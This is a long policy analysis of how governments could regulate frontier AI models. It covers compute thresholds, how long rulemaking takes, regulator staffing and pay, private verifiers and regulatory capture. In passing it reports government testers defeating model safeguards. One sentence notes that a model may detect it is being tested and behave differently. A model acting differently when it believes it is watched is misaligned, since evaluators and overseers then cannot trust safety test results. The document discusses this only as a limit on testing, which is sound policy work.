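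Principles still need updating, but officials do much of this by interpreting them. If a regulator accepts a safeguard in March and rejects the same one in September, it has in effect changed the rule for that company. It can do this in an afternoon, without publishing a draft or consulting anyone. That is an advantage in an emergency, but it also makes arbitrary or unequal treatment harder to notice.

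A principle also binds only the companies and models that the law covers. Coverage usually depends on a compute threshold, which is itself a rule, so even a law built on principles tends to contain a number that someone has to keep up to date.

### How a threshold goes out of date

A compute threshold can become too narrow as training methods improve, or too broad as computing gets cheaper and ordinary models from smaller companies cross it.

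*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), compares versions of SB 1047, the California frontier safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The version the state Senate passed in May covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that developers could expect it to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that many operations. This second test would have covered models that matched that performance with less compute. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, the Assembly removed the second test and required that training also cost more than $100 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the cost threshold.

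Sometimes a rule's technical measure stops working. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by how many million theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary computers soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly. The LawAI paper describes the controls as ineffective at best for several years after the measure eventually became obsolete.

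The same could happen to training compute. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues, as Park does about the Korean threshold, that training compute misses what models gain from reasoning for longer. A regulator that can change only the number of training operations can't switch to a different measure. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 avoided this problem by letting the Commerce Department define the "set of technical conditions" for the order's reporting duties.

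### One model under five systems

Suppose Alder, the invented company in the FRONTIER Act's top tier, trains a second model with 5 × 10^25 operations, half the usual 10^26 threshold. Testers then find that the model can break into well-defended company networks without human help. The government wants its frontier AI rules to cover the model.

A US agency with broad authority to revise its own thresholds, like the one in the Center for AI Policy's model bill, would normally do so through notice-and-comment rulemaking. According to the LawAI paper, this process takes several months to several years to produce a final rule. White House review of important rules typically adds several months. The final rule would take effect at least 30 to 60 days after publication.

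The agency could move faster if it had "good cause" to skip some or all of these steps. In October 2023 the Commerce Department waived the usual 30-day wait for an interim rule on selling advanced AI chips to China. If the need were similarly urgent, the agency might cover Alder's model within weeks, but a court could later rule that it should have followed the full procedure. Congress could also shorten the procedure in the statute.

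The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would let the Under Secretary "by regulation increase" the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but nobody in the executive branch could lower them. The bill tells the Under Secretary to aim for thresholds that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances are a reason to lower the compute threshold, so the Under Secretary could conclude that 10^26 was too high and still be unable to lower it. A summary from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office describes the power as "calibrated to reach the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk", but raising a threshold can only remove developers from the bill's coverage.

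Alder's size makes no difference. The company is already in the top tier, but its safety framework and incident reports have to cover only its frontier models. The Secretary of Commerce could not issue an emergency order against the smaller model either. The one narrow exception is that an order already in force against Alder's larger model would normally extend to the smaller one if Alder then trained it largely on the larger model's outputs. The smaller model would also come under the Act if Alder kept training it until the total passed 10^26 operations.

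The Under Secretary has more freedom over what companies must do for covered models. The bill requires a review of the minimum requirements for safety frameworks at least once a year, and the Under Secretary can tighten them. But covering Alder's smaller model would take a new Act of Congress, and the bill's preemption clause would limit what states could do to fill the gap.

There are sensible reasons to let the threshold be raised but not lowered. Computing will get cheaper, and without an increase the Act might eventually burden universities and start-ups that pose little danger. Companies also have reason to worry about an official who could extend the law to them by rule. But the bill offers no way to correct a threshold that has become too high. It also makes every change wait at least 180 days after publication. Such a delay would help companies prepare for new duties, but because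 the threshold can only rise, it only postpones their release from old ones.

Britain has no frontier AI threshold, but an Act could set one at 10^26 operations and let a minister change it by statutory instrument, the usual form for British regulations. Under the negative procedure, the instrument normally takes effect at least 21 days after it reaches Parliament, and either House can reject it within 40 days. Under the affirmative procedure, both Houses must approve it first. Consultation and drafting could take months before either procedure begins.

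The Act could also let a minister change the threshold immediately in an emergency and seek approval afterwards. England's first coronavirus lockdown regulations took effect this way on 26 March 2020, and the Commons did not debate them until 4 May.

South Korea's Act leaves the threshold to a presidential decree, so the government could lower it without a vote in the National Assembly. The science ministry would publish a draft, normally for at least 40 days of comment, and then take it through legal review and the cabinet. The original decree took about four months from published draft to final text. In May 2026 the ministry proposed further changes to accompany amendments due in July, which suggests a simple revision could take two or three months. The government might also have to change the decree's other tests if Alder could argue that its model did not use state-of-the-art technology.

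Japan uses guidelines and has no compute threshold to lower. The government could publish advice on models with strong hacking abilities, regardless of how much compute went into them, as soon as it had agreed on the wording. Alder could ignore the advice without penalty.

| System | Who could bring the model under the rules | Likely time | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| US agency with broad authority | The agency | Several months to several years, or weeks with good cause | Public comment, White House review and the courts |
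| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | Congress | However long a new Act takes | Votes in both houses and the president's signature |
| UK statutory instrument, if an Act allowed one | A minister | Weeks to months, or days in an emergency | Parliament can reject it, and courts can strike it down |
| Korean presidential decree | The president and cabinet | Perhaps two to four months | Public comment, legal review and the courts |
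| Japanese guidelines | The government, by advice only | Perhaps weeks | Few, since companies need not comply |

The European Union's AI Act would already cover Alder's model. It presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, designate an equally capable model below that threshold. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, notes that the Commission can amend the threshold by delegated act, a rule that supplements or amends parts of an EU law. California's SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment.

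### How long rulemaking takes

US federal agencies have been slow to make rules, according to the best-known figures. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 16 rules and found that they had taken about four years on average, with a range from about one year to nearly fourteen. In 2012 the GAO found that workplace safety standards issued between 1981 and 2010 had taken more than seven years on average.

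These averages probably overstate how long it would take to change a compute threshold, because setting a new number for a handful of developers is much simpler than writing a safety standard for thousands of workplaces. But the developers are rich and could contest the agency's evidence at every stage. A year seems a reasonable guess for an ordinary revision, though nobody has completed a US rulemaking of this kind.

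The closest attempt followed Biden's executive order. The order set a provisional threshold of 10^26 operations that applied until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, so companies' duties did not have to wait for the department's rule. The department proposed a reporting rule in September 2024, almost eleven months after the order, and had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

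Congress can set deadlines for issuing rules, but agencies often miss them. In July 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act gave the Securities and Exchange Commission 270 days to make oil, gas and mining companies disclose their payments to governments. The commission took 25 months. A court struck down that rule in 2013, Congress overturned the second version in 2017, and the commission adopted a third in December 2020. This is an unusually bad case, but it shows that a deadline does not guarantee a lasting rule.

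The FRONTIER Act sets a 180-day deadline for each of three sets of rules. A 60-day comment period would take a third of that time. In the other four months, a new office would have to hire staff, write the drafts, answer the comments and complete any White House review. A delay to the rules on licensing private verifiers would postpone the largest developers' duty to hire one. If those rules took four years, the average in GAO's 16 cases, the first compulsory assessment might take place five and a half years after enactment.

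South Korea was faster, but still took about thirteen months to get from the Assembly's vote in December 2024 to a final decree. Its later proposals suggest that revising a rule takes much less time than writing the first one. If that holds elsewhere, a legislature would benefit from creating the regulator and its first rules before any rule needs to change urgently.

Even a quick revision has to allow for further progress in training methods. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. If the government took four months to lower the threshold to 5 × 10^25 operations, developers could by then reproduce Alder's model with about 3.5 × 10^25. If it took two years, they would need only about 5.6 × 10^24. The regulator would have to set the new threshold well below the compute used to train the model that had alarmed it, and would then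 cover many harmless models as well.

### Speed against scrutiny

Some of the delay in American rulemaking serves a purpose. Public comments can reveal that a draft threshold would cover models the agency didn't mean to regulate, such as a weather model or a translation system. The agency also has to publish its reasons, which companies and the public can then challenge. British ministers can move faster partly because Parliament rarely stops them; the Commons last rejected a statutory instrument in 1979.

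US courts no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. They also require clear authority from Congress when an agency decides matters of great economic or political significance, and the Institute for Law & AI thinks the definition of "frontier AI" could be such a matter. Congress could avoid many legal challenges to the definition by expressly letting the agency set and revise it, though a court might still object if the statute gave the agency very broad power with little guidance.

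The scrutiny a new threshold deserves depends partly on what it would require companies to do. The agency could reasonably act fast if companies crossing the threshold only had to file a short report, because a mistake would do little harm. But if they had to wait for a licence, a mistake could keep a harmless product off the market for months. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, support using different criteria for different AI policies. A statute could therefore set a low threshold for reporting and a higher one for audits or licences. Officials would then have some information about Alder's smaller model before deciding whether to restrict it.

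A regulator could also rely less on model thresholds. The Carnegie Endowment warns that a regulator may struggle to keep the criteria for covering models up to date, so it proposes regulating the large companies that build the most powerful models. US law already does this in financial services and insurance, where products also change quickly. That approach could cover everything Alder trains without a new rule for each model. But it would miss an equally dangerous model from a company too small to qualify, so the regulator would still need a way to add developers.

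A legislature could also let officials act first and have their decision reviewed later. For example, a statute might allow them to place one named model under the rules for 90 days if they published their reasons. The rules would then stop applying to that model unless the agency completed a normal rulemaking or the legislature approved an extension. This would cover Alder's model without burdening every other developer above 5 × 10^25 operations. It seems better than either a threshold that can only rise or an unrestricted power to lower it. It would work only if officials learned about the model in time, which is another reason for a broad duty to report.

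### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful measurement would be how long a dangerous capability takes to appear in a model below a compute threshold after it first appears in one above it. A testing institute such as AISI could measure this by giving successive models the same tests and recording the compute used to train each one. The institute would need developers' cooperation or a legal right to request the compute figures.

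If the gap were usually three years or more, ordinary notice-and-comment rulemaking could probably keep up, and the case for emergency shortcuts would be weak. If it were six months, even an efficient agency would usually be late, and officials would need the power to designate individual models. If the gap varied widely between capabilities, there would be a stronger case for separate thresholds for, say, hacking and biology.

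The EU and South Korea could show how governments use these powers. The European Commission's first designation of a model below its threshold would show how long the process takes from alert to binding decision. South Korea's government can already lower its threshold without the Assembly's approval, so slow procedure would not explain leaving it at 10^26 if dangerous capabilities appeared in smaller models.

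## Whether a regulator could hire and pay for the expertise

A regulator that could change a threshold in a week would still need staff who knew where to set it. Few people have tested a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and a large share of them work for the companies the regulator would oversee. Britain has shown that a government can hire some of these people. It is less clear whether a government could hire enough of them to use binding powers well, or whether even good testers know enough to justify every power in the proposals.

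### Five jobs and the people who could do them

| Job | What officials would have to judge | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Whether a model can break into a network, say, or help to make a pathogen | Machine learning engineers working with hackers, biologists and chemists |
| Reading safety plans | Whether a developer's risk thresholds and safeguards are strict enough | Risk analysts, and people who have built such safeguards |
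| Licensing private verifiers | Whether a verifier's methods are sound and its staff independent | Experienced testers, and auditors who can trace its income |
| Writing standards | Which requirements would reduce risk and be hard to game | Lawyers and economists working with testers |
| Handling incidents | What happened, whether it is still happening, and whether to stop the model | Security investigators who are on call |

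The other four jobs all draw on experience of testing. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, the Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if new technology makes its methods obsolete. An official who had never tested a recent model would struggle to tell when that had happened. The bill also calls for procedures to form panels of experts on particular catastrophic risks, who would advise on granting and revoking licences. Panels should help with subjects such as virology, but a panel that meets every few months can't handle an urgent incident.

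Governments could leave some of the auditing to private firms. Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, drew on nine safety-critical regimes to work out who should audit which parts of advanced AI. They recommend that public bodies be directly involved in safety-critical evaluations, especially white-box and gray-box tests, in which testers can see all or some of a model's internal workings. They reason that the risks are large, the information is sensitive, and companies' claims are expensive to check. Private firms under public oversight might be more efficient at black-box tests, which use only the model's inputs and outputs, and at audits of a company's governance and security.

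Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would mostly read reports from private verifiers. The office would therefore need fewer testers but would also find it harder to notice a poor report.

### Why finding a danger is easier than certifying safety

AISI's published evaluations show that government testers can find dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on tests of more than 30 models over two years. Testers defeated every system's safeguards, but doing so was getting harder. For two models released six months apart, the time experts needed to unlock help with biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours. In April 2026 AISI had Anthropic's first Mythos model try a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, and the model completed it in three of ten attempts.

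Three successes are enough to show that the model can do it, at least on a network without active defenders. Ten failures would have shown much less. Suppose a model's true chance of success on each attempt is r. The chance that it fails n independent attempts in a row is (1 − r)^n. Testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any r that would make such a run of failures less than 5% likely. For large n, that leaves

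r < 3/n, approximately

If ten attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%. If 300 attempts all fail, it could still be 1%, and at that rate criminals who made 10,000 attempts might succeed 100 times.

Even this calculation overstates how well the tests work, because it assumes that criminals will try the same things as the testers. Criminals can choose other methods, connect the model to better software, or wait until someone publishes a new way round the safeguards. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. More money would pay for more attempts and more imaginative testers, but it wouldn't remove these problems.

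Aviation authorities expect a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft would have to fly nonstop for about 114,000 years to cover that many hours, so engineers instead test the parts, work out how each could fail, and calculate the chance that the backups fail too. Nobody understands the inside of a frontier model well enough to make a similar calculation, so even the best-funded regulator could not currently certify one as safe the way aviation authorities certify an aircraft.

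A regulator needs different amounts of knowledge for different powers. To order a repair, officials need one working attack that the developer can reproduce. To refuse a licence because a model has shown a dangerous ability, they need the same evidence and a rule about how much ability is too much. To certify that a model is safe, they would need knowledge that nobody has, inside or outside government. A more accurate licence would certify that named testers, with a stated level of access and number of hours, had failed to defeat the safeguards. That would still be useful, particularly if testers spent more hours on models that could do more harm, but it would require monitoring after release.

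### Budgets and staff

CAISI has very little money for even the simplest of these tasks. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, say the spending package provided "up to $10 million", so CAISI was not guaranteed the full amount. The package set a minimum of $55 million for AI measurement work at CAISI's parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). House members who asked for more money in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) counted CAISI's $10 million as part of that $55 million.

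Alder, the invented company that spends $12 billion on AI over three years, would get through CAISI's annual budget in about 22 hours.

The table below compares CAISI with other bodies. The figures are rounded official numbers from various years between 2023 and 2026, except CAISI's staff count, which is an estimate.

| Body | Annual budget | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Up to $10 million | Probably a few dozen |
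| AISI | About £66 million | More than 100 technical staff |
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission's budget | More than 125 |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | About $950 million | About 2,800 |
| US Federal Aviation Administration, safety branch only | About $1.8 billion | More than 7,000 |
| US Food and Drug Administration, all products | About $7 billion | About 18,000 before cuts in 2025 |

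These totals exaggerate the gap, because the established regulators oversee far more companies and products. The medicines regulator also inspects food, and many of the aviation branch's staff deal with pilots and repair shops. Counting the EU AI Office's whole staff, however, understates the gap, since some of them promote AI or fund research and don't work on testing frontier models.

Nuclear power is probably the closest comparison, because it has few sites and its accidents can be enormous. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has about 30 employees for each of America's 94 working reactors, though some of those employees oversee other things, such as medical isotopes. If an AI regulator needed 30 to 50 people for each of ten frontier developers, it would employ 300 to 500. Stein and his co-authors also think that auditing advanced AI in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the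 EU could take hundreds of public employees. At $300,000 each, including office costs but not computing, 300 to 500 people would cost $90 million to $150 million a year.

That is close to the estimate of Jay Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's lead sponsor, who told a House hearing in July that CAISI would really need closer to $100 million a year. Britain already spends about that much. A regulator of this size would cost about a tenth as much as the nuclear regulator, so the total cost is not a strong argument against creating it.

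### Pay

Hiring is harder than finding the money. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said at the same hearing that the experts needed for testing could easily earn more in the private sector. The General Schedule, the ordinary federal pay scale, has a maximum of just under $200,000 a year. Senior researchers at the leading AI companies can earn several times as much, often largely in shares.

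AISI has nevertheless recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with advertised salaries for technical staff of up to about £145,000, which is generous for the British civil service but modest for the industry. Some people evidently accept lower pay for work they think matters and for early access to every company's models. But AISI is a research institute, and the same people might be less keen to review compliance reports and prepare for lawsuits. The EU AI Office, which hired many of its technology specialists as contract agents on the Commission's ordinary pay scales, will be a good test of whether a body with enforcement powers can attract them.

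### An office in one line of definitions

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act knew about these problems when they wrote their June draft. The draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI and let the centre charge fees and pay critical technical experts more than the General Schedule allows, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, from Rep. Trahan's office. It also let the Labor Department hire up to 20 AI experts at the top grade of the General Schedule. The sponsors apparently thought normal pay would attract people to study AI's effect on jobs but not to test frontier models.

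The July bill dropped most of this. It creates the regulator in its definitions section, where paragraph 21 defines the Under Secretary as an official "who shall be appointed by the Secretary". No section sets up an office, authorises money for it or gives it special hiring powers, and the regulator has only a narrow power to charge fees. The search for an Under Secretary and staff would therefore use up part of the 180 days allowed for the first rules. An unprepared office would probably miss the deadline or write rules that copy what the developers already do.

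The lack of a clause authorising money matters less than the lack of hiring powers. Such a clause wouldn't provide any money, because Congress has to appropriate it separately, and Congress can fund an office that no statute has authorised. CAISI has received money for three years although, as FedScoop reported in June, Congress had never formally authorised it. But officials can't exceed the legal pay scale just because they have the money. Existing exceptions for scarce skills might help, but the sponsors evidently didn't think in June that these were enough.

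The Secretary of Commerce could also move CAISI's staff into the new office, which would give the Under Secretary some experienced testers on the first day. But CAISI is small, and two of its prominent figures, Chris Fall and Paul Christiano, left around the time the bill appeared.

A lack of expert staff would also make the bill's strongest power, the Secretary's power to suspend a model, harder to use. The government would have to produce adequate evidence at a hearing within weeks of a suspension. Without its own testers, the office would have to get that evidence from the developer, a private verifier or a team borrowed from another agency.

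Trahan's November revision only partly answers this criticism. It would create a statutory Office of AI Security with a Senate-confirmed head, so the regulator would no longer depend on a definition. But neither Broadband Breakfast nor Lau and colleagues mention a budget, fees or special pay in their accounts of the unreleased text. Senate confirmation often takes months, so if the 180-day deadlines remain, the rules could be due before the office has a permanent head.

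### H.R. 9363 and a testing centre without powers

Obernolte is also sponsoring H.R. 9363, which would write a federal testing centre into law. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) names it the Center for AI Security and Innovation and places it in NIST. The centre would measure risks to national and economic security and sign voluntary agreements with developers to test their models, including in classified settings. The bill authorises $20 million a year, twice CAISI's current budget. Obernolte proposed raising this to $100 million, then withdrew his amendment because nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment.

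The bill lets the Secretary of Commerce hire up to 15 scientists, engineers and other professionals outside the normal rules and pay them as much as the vice president's official salary, a little under $300,000. Fifteen people at the maximum would cost about $4.4 million, less than a quarter of the budget, so the Secretary would reach the limit on these hires well before running out of money. Fifteen excellent testers could do a lot of good research, but they could not keep up with every major release and also investigate incidents.

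The bill gives the centre's director no regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement authority. It would also bar federal, state and local governments from regulating a company's related activities using information that the company gave the centre. This protection might make companies more candid, which is the argument for keeping AISI separate from a British regulator. But it would also make the centre much less useful to the office that the FRONTIER Act would create. If a developer's files revealed a dangerous fault to the centre, the Under Secretary might still have to obtain the same facts another way. It is unclear whether the ban covers results from the centre's own tests, because the bill refers to information that a company shares or provides.

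The centre would close five years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. That makes a career there look risky, though it may not deter an engineer who plans to stay for two years.

The Science Committee approved H.R. 9363 unanimously in the summer. Neither it nor the committee's other AI bills had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Obernolte hoped to combine the pieces of the original draft into one bill for a vote in December. Like the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9363 will lapse in early January if it doesn't pass.

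### Fees, higher pay, borrowed staff and private verifiers

Fees would solve most of the budget problem. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gets nearly half of its budget from fees. After Congress introduced fees for drug reviews in 1992, the FDA hired more reviewers, and its median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. Fees would also fund Jayapal's proposed charter authority.

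Five frontier developers could fund a $100 million regulator for $20 million each, or half of one percent of Alder's annual spending on AI. But if one of them moved its training abroad or stopped building frontier models, the regulator would lose a fifth of its income, and officials might consider that loss when deciding whether to shut down a model. American drug companies also negotiate the terms of their fees with their regulator every five years. A safer design would fix the levy in the statute, pay it to the Treasury and let Congress set the regulator's budget separately. But the regulator would then depend on Congress, which has given CAISI the same $10 million three years in a row.

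Higher pay is the simplest remedy, and it leaves officials less dependent on the industry than fees or borrowed staff would. The regulator still can't match what the companies offer, so higher pay would mainly widen the group of people willing to take the job. It could also cause resentment in a department where a new engineer earned more than the Secretary.

Secondments, in which a company or university lends staff for a limited period, offer skills that a government couldn't afford to buy. Kratsios wants talented people to come for "tours of duty". But an engineer who expects to return to OpenAI next year may hesitate to embarrass the company, and will learn its rivals' secrets while in government. To limit this problem, the June draft would have required outside fellows, contractors and consultants working on AI for an agency, along with the agency's head, to certify that the outsiders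 would not perform inherently governmental functions. Under this rule, a borrowed engineer could probably have run a test but not decided whether to revoke a licence. Permanent officials would still have needed to understand the test well enough to make that decision. H.R. 9363 allows exchanges with similar institutes abroad, which are a better source of staff in one respect, because someone on loan from AISI would know the work and wouldn't be returning to a developer.

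The government can also use an agency that already has experts. Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, which he introduced in November with the New York Republican Mike Lawler, would have developers give the National Security Agency access to their models before release. The agency employs many skilled hackers with security clearances, though it is less obviously equipped to judge biological risks. The agency would have 30 days to review a model and could take another 30 if needed. Release would generally depend on the developer following its recommendations, but if the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model, MeriTalk reports.

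Because of that default, an overworked agency under Gottheimer's bill lets models through, so developers who dislike reviews would gain from budget cuts. A licensing law instead gives developers a reason to want the agency properly funded, since understaffing holds up their products.

Private verifiers can pay market salaries and recover the cost from the developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside auditors verify companies' claims about safety and security and evaluate their systems and practices against standards. The auditors would have deep and secure access to non-public information, so they could discover much more than they could by only questioning a chatbot. However, verifiers would recruit from the same small group of experts as the government and could outbid it. A law that required private verification without raising public pay might leave the regulator with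 fewer people able to check the verifiers' work.

The verifiers would depend on the developers for their income. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on whether the audit industry remains independent of the companies it audits. Congress could learn from the report that a verifier had grown too close to its clients, but only officials who understood the tests could tell whether the verifier's conclusions were wrong.

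Aviation shows the danger of delegating safety checks. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and the agency's engineers did not fully understand the flight-control software that contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. An independent verifier should be freer to object than a manufacturer's employee, but a government that hires private verifiers still needs a team that can repeat some of their tests without warning and compare the results. Repeating one test in ten would take far fewer people than repeating them all, and it would give the verifiers a good reason to do every test carefully.

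## Whether industry or politicians would control the regulator

Even a regulator with excellent staff might serve the wrong people. It might serve the industry it oversees rather than the public, which is called regulatory capture. A president or minister might also use the regulator to help friendly companies or punish critical ones. Guarding against both is hard because rules that limit politicians' influence also leave fewer people able to correct a captured regulator.

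### How capture works

Companies seldom need bribery to capture a regulator. A regulator that can't measure a danger itself has to rely on people who can, and in AI many of them work for the developers. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) points out that governments have no agreed standard for judging the severity of a jailbreak, a technique that gets round a model's safeguards. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. These criteria seem sensible, and a new regulator would probably welcome them. But if it adopted them, officials would be judging the companies' products by a standard the companies had written.

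Anthropic has also offered the US government a large amount of computing power, as well as staff to work alongside government testers. CAISI has at most $10 million a year, so it would find this help difficult to refuse and would later come to depend on it.

Officials who hope to work for a developer have a reason not to annoy it, even if nobody has promised them a job. But the prospect of a private job can also make officials tougher. Ed deHaan and three co-authors found in 2015 that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined private law firms had generally pursued companies more aggressively, perhaps to show how good they were.

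Lobbying works partly because a few companies care about a rule far more than anyone else does. Suppose a rule transfers $1 billion from the public to five developers. Each developer gains $200 million, enough to justify hiring many lawyers, while each American loses about $3 and has little reason to read the draft. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation for this reason and shape it for their own benefit.

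Capture can also produce strict rules, so a strict rule doesn't prove that a regulator is independent. Alder, the invented company with revenue of $6 billion over three years, takes in about $2 billion a year. A requirement that costs every developer $50 million a year would take about 2.5% of Alder's revenue and half the revenue of a rival that takes in $100 million. If the rival left the market and Alder won customers worth more than $50 million a year in profit, Alder would gain from the rule.

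### The Atomic Energy Commission and the Civil Aeronautics Board

The US Atomic Energy Commission is usually cited as the cautionary example. A 1954 law required it both to encourage private companies to build nuclear power stations and to protect the public from the stations' hazards. In the mid-1960s, experts working for the commission updated an earlier study of severe reactor accidents and found that the consequences could be much worse than the study had estimated. The commission did not publish the update and released the papers only in 1973. At hearings that began in 1972, engineers from the commission's own laboratories doubted that emergency cooling systems would work as the commission assumed. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission, gave its regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and moved its promotional work elsewhere.

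However, the Atomic Energy Commission had been getting stricter before Congress broke it up. It separated its regulatory staff from its promotional staff in 1961, and by the end of the decade utilities were complaining about licensing delays. When a court ruled in 1971 that the commission had neglected environmental effects, its new chairman, James Schlesinger, accepted the ruling and told the industry that solving its problems was not the commission's job.

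The split did not cure the problem at once. Most of the regulatory staff moved to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the presidential commission that investigated the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island found that the old promotional attitude still influenced them. Later critics complained that the regulator was too restrictive. It authorised no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012, though high costs and weak demand for electricity explain much of that.

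The Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airlines' routes and fares from 1938, is clearer evidence of industry influence. Between 1950 and 1974 it granted none of the 79 applications it received from companies that wanted to enter the scheduled airline business. Existing airlines could argue at hearings that the public didn't need a newcomer. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas were outside the Board's control, and they charged roughly half as much for trips of similar length.

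Yet the protected airlines usually earned less than the 12% return the Board considered fair. They could not compete on price, so they competed with extra flights and better meals. The Board also used profitable routes to support flights to small towns, which many members of Congress wanted. Under Alfred Kahn, an economist who became chairman in 1977, the Board let airlines cut fares and enter new routes over the objections of most of the big carriers. Congress then deregulated the industry in 1978, and the Board closed at the end of 1984.

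Congress had told both regulators to develop their industries, so some of their apparent capture was compliance with the law. A frontier AI law could avoid this by giving safety to a body with no duty to promote AI. South Korea's science ministry both promotes AI and oversees its safety, and an Under Secretary in the US Commerce Department would report to a secretary with both duties. The Board's record also suggests that officials deciding on an AI licence should not consider whether the market needs another developer. A different agency had handled airline safety since 1958, so Congress could abolish the Board's control over entry and fares without changing the safety rules.

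### What the laboratories' support for regulation shows

The costs a proposal would impose on a company and its rivals are a better guide to the company's motives than its support or opposition. Some people infer from a company's support for regulation that it expects to control the regulator, and the same people often treat opposition as proof that it puts profit first. If they see bad motives in either position, they can learn little from which one the company takes.

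Some of the burdens the leading developers accept are real. Anthropic has committed to give the US government early access to important new models and their safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the day the company had to withdraw its newest models, repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. The heaviest duties in the FRONTIER Act would also fall on companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and spare their smaller competitors, which is hard to explain as a plan to raise rivals' costs.

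But the companies also want limits on the regulator. Their proposals tend to override state laws or to require tests without settling who may act on a bad result. Anthropic wants any power to block a model to be governed by a transparent, fair and clear process set in statute. This is a good principle, and it would also protect Anthropic from another sudden order. A company can sincerely want regulation and still prefer a regulator that rarely constrains it, so a bill's text is a better guide to its likely effects than the list of companies that endorse it.

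Parts of the industry also disagree about how AI should be regulated. In March 2026, a White House framework asked Congress not to create an AI rulemaking body. The head of government affairs at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz called the framework "a big step", while the leader of a campaign group backed by Anthropic compared it to saccharine (Gold 2026, *The White House just laid out how it wants to regulate AI*). These divisions make it harder for the industry as a whole to capture a regulator, though one faction still might.

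Companies can influence policy even when there is no agency to capture. Trump withdrew the first version of his executive order of 2 June 2026 after several prominent technology executives reportedly objected to it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). The draft would have given the government 90 days to review a model before release, and the final order cut this to 30 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

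### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up a three-step review. Agencies first develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers of those models may offer the government up to 30 days of early access, and may work with officials to choose the trusted partners who get the models next.

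The review covers only part of the danger, since a model that was unusually good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The order does not specify what officials may do if they dislike what they find. A company that thinks officials have treated it unfairly cannot sue under the order, because under section 5 it creates no enforceable right.

Much also depends on the framework that agencies finalised in August. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October, and that it was unclear which models it covers and who has access to it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the big companies had read it, while open-source developers had largely missed the preview. Companies that know the rules can plan releases around them,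 while newcomers may have to guess.

However, the framework's reported content complicates the charge of favouritism. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) describes a plan that would spare many of the large companies' cheaper competitors from review. The exemption may leave a security gap, but it would not raise those competitors' costs.

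Critics argue that the framework amounts to licensing. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary in name only. A law firm's analysis, Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*, suggests that companies may feel obliged to take part because refusing could bring national security scrutiny and damage their reputations.

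The best evidence for this argument came from Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. In July a congressman asked him whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's path, according to S&P Global (2026).

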